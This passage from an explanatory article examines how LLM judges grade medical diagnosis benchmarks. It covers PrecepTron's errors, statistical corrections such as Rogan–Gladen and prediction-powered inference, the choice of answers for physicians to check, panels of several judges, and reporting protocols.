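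This is good evidence that PrecepTron can substitute for those panels, but it isn't independent evidence that the panels were right. PrecepTron was trained on their scores, so its grades should lead to similar conclusions if the training worked. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits each panel's preferences and biases.

The 92% agreement on CPC cases counts a 4 as agreeing with a 5, so it doesn't show how closely PrecepTron would reproduce an accuracy figure. Buckley and colleagues also divided the data by case, so they tested the judge on new cases but not specifically on answers from new models.

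The grader's dependence on one panel can be useful, however. Buckley and colleagues suggest training another copy of the grader on a different panel's scores, for example specialists' instead of generalists'. If the two copies graded the same answers and ranked the models differently, the ranking would depend on which panel's standard was used. Physicians would have to score only the training and test examples, not every answer in the benchmark.

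### Grading answers based on 40 words

An experiment that would have been impractical with physicians revealed one of PrecepTron's mistakes. Buckley and colleagues took 50 CPC cases published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ends, and showed GPT-5 increasingly long openings of each. The openings grew by 10 tokens at a time at first, then by 100, to a maximum of 1,000. This produced about 28 answers per case, or up to 1,400 for one model.

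PrecepTron produced the figures given earlier for 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), where the right diagnosis came first in 12% of cases and in the top ten in 42%. In one of the successful cases, GPT-5 was given only the information that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted. It ranked anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, an autoimmune brain disease that was part of the reference diagnosis, first. This was little more than an informed guess, because GPT-5 had no symptoms to go on.

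Another answer was wrongly counted as a success. The patient was a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, and the reference diagnosis was an esophageal–pericardial fistula, an abnormal passage between the esophagus and the sac around the heart. It had formed after a catheter procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. PrecepTron gave a 5 to GPT-5's list, whose first three diagnoses were atrial fibrillation caused by an overactive thyroid, atrial fibrillation from age-related changes in the heart, and atrial flutter, a related rhythm problem.

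Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect the leniency of the original physicians. It seems worse than borderline, since a score of 5 requires the list to include the actual diagnosis and no entry mentions a fistula. The words "atrial fibrillation" may have caused the error, because they appear in the reference diagnosis as the reason for the procedure. Only seven cases (14%) counted as solved under top-3 scoring, so one false match like this adds two percentage points.

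A stricter judge would have rejected that list but still accepted the lucky guesses. Calibration doesn't settle whether one correct entry out of ten should count as a solved case, and counting such cases as solved more than tripled the score here.

### Correcting the score

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and correct its score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the formula for measured accuracy, with the same symbols:

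a = (m + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a judge grades a model's answers to 400 cases and passes 280 of them (70%). Physicians and the judge then both grade 100 other answers from the same model. The physicians find 70 correct and 30 incorrect. The judge accepted 63 of the 70 and rejected 27 of the 30, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.75

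The corrected accuracy is 75%. But 70 correct answers don't pin down the sensitivity very well. A result of 63 out of 70 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 81% to 95%, and over that range the corrected accuracy goes from 85% down to 71%. A proper standard error has to include this uncertainty:

SE = √[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + a² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

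Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded (400), and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the physicians checked (70 and 30). The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 66% to 84%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment that widens it slightly to 65% to 85%. Grading more cases with the judge would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited cases the margin would be about seven points either way, because physicians checked only 100 answers.

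Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the same data without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the physicians' pass rate minus the judge's on the small set. Of the 100 checked answers, the physicians passed 70 and the judge passed 66 (63 correct and 3 incorrect). The judge passed 70% of the large set, so the estimate is 70% + (70% − 66%) = 74%. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible.

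| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on 400 answers, uncorrected | 70% | 66% to 74% |
| Physicians' verdicts on 100 answers, no judge | 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 75% | 66% to 84% |
| PPI | 74% | 66% to 82% |
| PPI++ | 72% | 66% to 79% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. Although their formulas look different, all three corrections start from the physicians' 70% and add a multiple of four points, the amount by which the judge's score on the 400 answers exceeded its score on the 100. PPI adds all four points, and PPI++ adds about 60% of that. Rogan–Gladen divides the four points by Youden's J, here 0.8, and adds five points. With a poor judge whose J was only 0.2, it would multiply the four points, and any chance error in them, by five.

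Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. In the example above, Rogan–Gladen is slightly less precise than the physicians' 100 verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested on this data was accurate enough for a Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

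Kim and colleagues handled their judge's errors differently, leaving the radiology models' scores unchanged and widening the confidence intervals. GPT-4o's score of 79.6% has a margin of 2.3 points, compared with about 1.8 from sampling cases alone. This is better than ignoring the errors, but the interval is still centered on the judge's score. The judge disagreed with radiologists on 12% of the checked answers, so if most of those errors went in one direction, GPT-4o's true accuracy could lie well outside the interval.

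### Which answers should physicians check?

PPI requires the answers that physicians check to be representative of the rest, and the simplest way to achieve this is to choose them at random. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation also assumes that researchers choose what to check without regard to earlier results. If physicians check only the answers that the judge accepted, they can find its false matches but not the correct answers it rejected.

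Checking a random sample of grades can turn up too few answers of the rarer kind to measure the grader's accuracy on them. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an LLM judge flagged 44% of 120 clinical answers as unsafe, but a majority of the physicians considered only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged all eight, a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity works out to only about 60%. Eight answers are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, so the researchers collected 72 more from kinds of questions that were likely to produce unsafe advice. They ignored the judge's labels when choosing these answers, because using them would have biased the estimate.

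The same study also had to discard some of the physicians' work. One physician marked 87.8% of a set of 90 answers as unsafe, compared with 5.8% on the other set. The physician's explanations for 79 of the 90 answers were almost identical. Any correction based on that physician's marks would have been badly wrong. Even with careful physicians, a corrected score reflects their panel's standards.

### Error rates from one model may not fit another

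Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them would save physicians the time it takes to check 100 answers for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen allows this if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, even when one model is much more accurate. Ordinary PPI does not allow such reuse. For example, the errors of the earlier judge, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, cancel out for a model that is right half the time. If physicians check the judge on that model, PPI makes no correction. The measured accuracy of a new model that is right in 90% of cases then stays at 82%, whereas Rogan–Gladen corrects it to 90%.

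Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another model can make a comparison worse if those rates differ between the models. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge marked more of model A's correct answers as wrong, so model B scored 4.9 points higher although A was actually five points better. Correcting both scores with the error rates for B gives 59.2% for A and 65% for B, which increases B's false lead to 5.8 points.

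Fiedler found this with real answers to academic questions. In the biology test described earlier, both judges wrongly put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind Qwen 2.5. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate checks correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at roughly 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

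Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before sharing error rates between them, but the shared correction can still mislead when the models pass this check. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead, by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other. When two diagnostic models have similar accuracy, physicians probably need to check answers from both.

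### Using several judges

Averaging several judges requires no training or formula, but *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether it works better than using a single judge. In a study by Verga and colleagues, a panel of smaller models agreed with people on answers to trivia questions more closely than GPT-4 did (κ = 0.906 against 0.841). But in a study by Croxford and colleagues, the best single judges graded summaries of patients' records better than panels of several models did.

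The results for diagnosis are closer to Croxford's. The combined score of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude reached only 83% agreement on CPC answers, lower than GPT-5 alone, because all three were too strict. On diagnostic reasoning, the combined score reached 44% agreement, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because averaging pulled down the scores from the one judge that had graded about right.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* includes a calculation of how much shared errors matter. If three judges each make a mistake on a fraction p of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

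3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each judge is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of three judges is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about 11%, so tripling the computing removes only about a quarter of the errors. The 0.6 is a rough assumption based on a finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, which isn't a correlation. No one seems to have measured the correlation for diagnostic grading.

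Researchers can also calibrate a panel of judges, as Bassett and colleagues did with the Johannesburg jury. They published results with and without the adjustment, so readers can see what difference it made. They also used fixed model versions and ran everything within four weeks. But nobody can rerun a panel of hosted models once a company retires one of them, and OpenAI is about to retire o3, one of the jury's three models.

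Using several judges may be more useful when researchers keep their verdicts separate. If each judge produces the same ranking of models, the ranking is less likely to depend on how one judge grades. Answers on which the judges disagree are also worth having physicians review. In the study of unsafe answers, two physicians reviewed 46 answers that the main judge had called unsafe and Claude Sonnet had called safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all of them. Reviewing only disputed answers can't reveal errors that all the judges make, so it doesn't replace checking a random sample.

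### What should a study publish?

Buckley and colleagues could re-score GPT-4's lists three years after the *JAMA* study because they still had the lists. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman worked on both papers. A team with only the published article would have had five of the 70 lists. Saved answers are therefore the most valuable thing to release, since anyone can grade them again with a new judge, a different matching rule or another panel.

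Repeating the original grading also requires the exact version of the judge and its full prompt, including the matching rule. Many studies leave these out. The MedJUDGE review of 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare found that 40% did not report their prompts. Thirteen had no human experts check the judge, and none tested whether its verdicts were stable over time.

The review proposes a framework that becomes stricter as the risk to patients rises. Benchmark research falls in the lowest tier, because its errors don't directly affect anyone's care. Buckley and colleagues offer a shorter protocol for researchers who want to use a judge on a new clinical task:

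| | Buckley and colleagues | MedJUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' scores | 50 to 100 answers of varied quality, two or more physicians each | Add physicians until agreement changes by less than 0.05 |
| Choice of judge | Compare several, and use a local model for protected data | Prefer a judge from a different family than the model graded |
| Examples in the prompt | Unreliable, so fine-tune if agreement is too low | A minimum requirement |
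| Bias checks | Length, AI or human authorship, own model family | Order, format and length, with more at higher risk |
| Changes to the judge | No step for this | Lock the version, retest after updates, regrade fixed cases |
| Details to report | Version, prompts, calibration data, agreement, scores where possible | Version, access dates, temperature, random seeds, agreement |

Both recommend reporting the agreement between physicians alongside the agreement between physicians and the judge. They disagree about examples in the prompt. Buckley and colleagues have the better evidence, at least for diagnosis, because they measured the effect and found that examples sometimes made grading worse. Croxford and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o.

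MedJUDGE gives stronger guidance on what to do after a study ends. It recommends regrading a fixed set of "sentinel" cases, which work like an anchor set, and investigating if performance changes by more than 5%. The review describes several of its numerical limits as starting points that have not yet been validated.

Neither protocol includes reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for every model compared. Fiedler's checklist comes closest. It covers both error rates, J, and the difference in J between models, each with a confidence interval. It also covers whether the score is corrected and whether the models share one set of error rates.

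Privacy rules can prevent researchers from releasing a study's answers, as with the emergency-room cases in GRAND-ROUNDS. Researchers can still publish four counts for each model: answers that both the judge and the physicians passed, answers that both failed, answers that only the judge passed, and answers that only the physicians passed. These counts reveal nothing about any patient and are enough to calculate the judge's error rates and correct the score.
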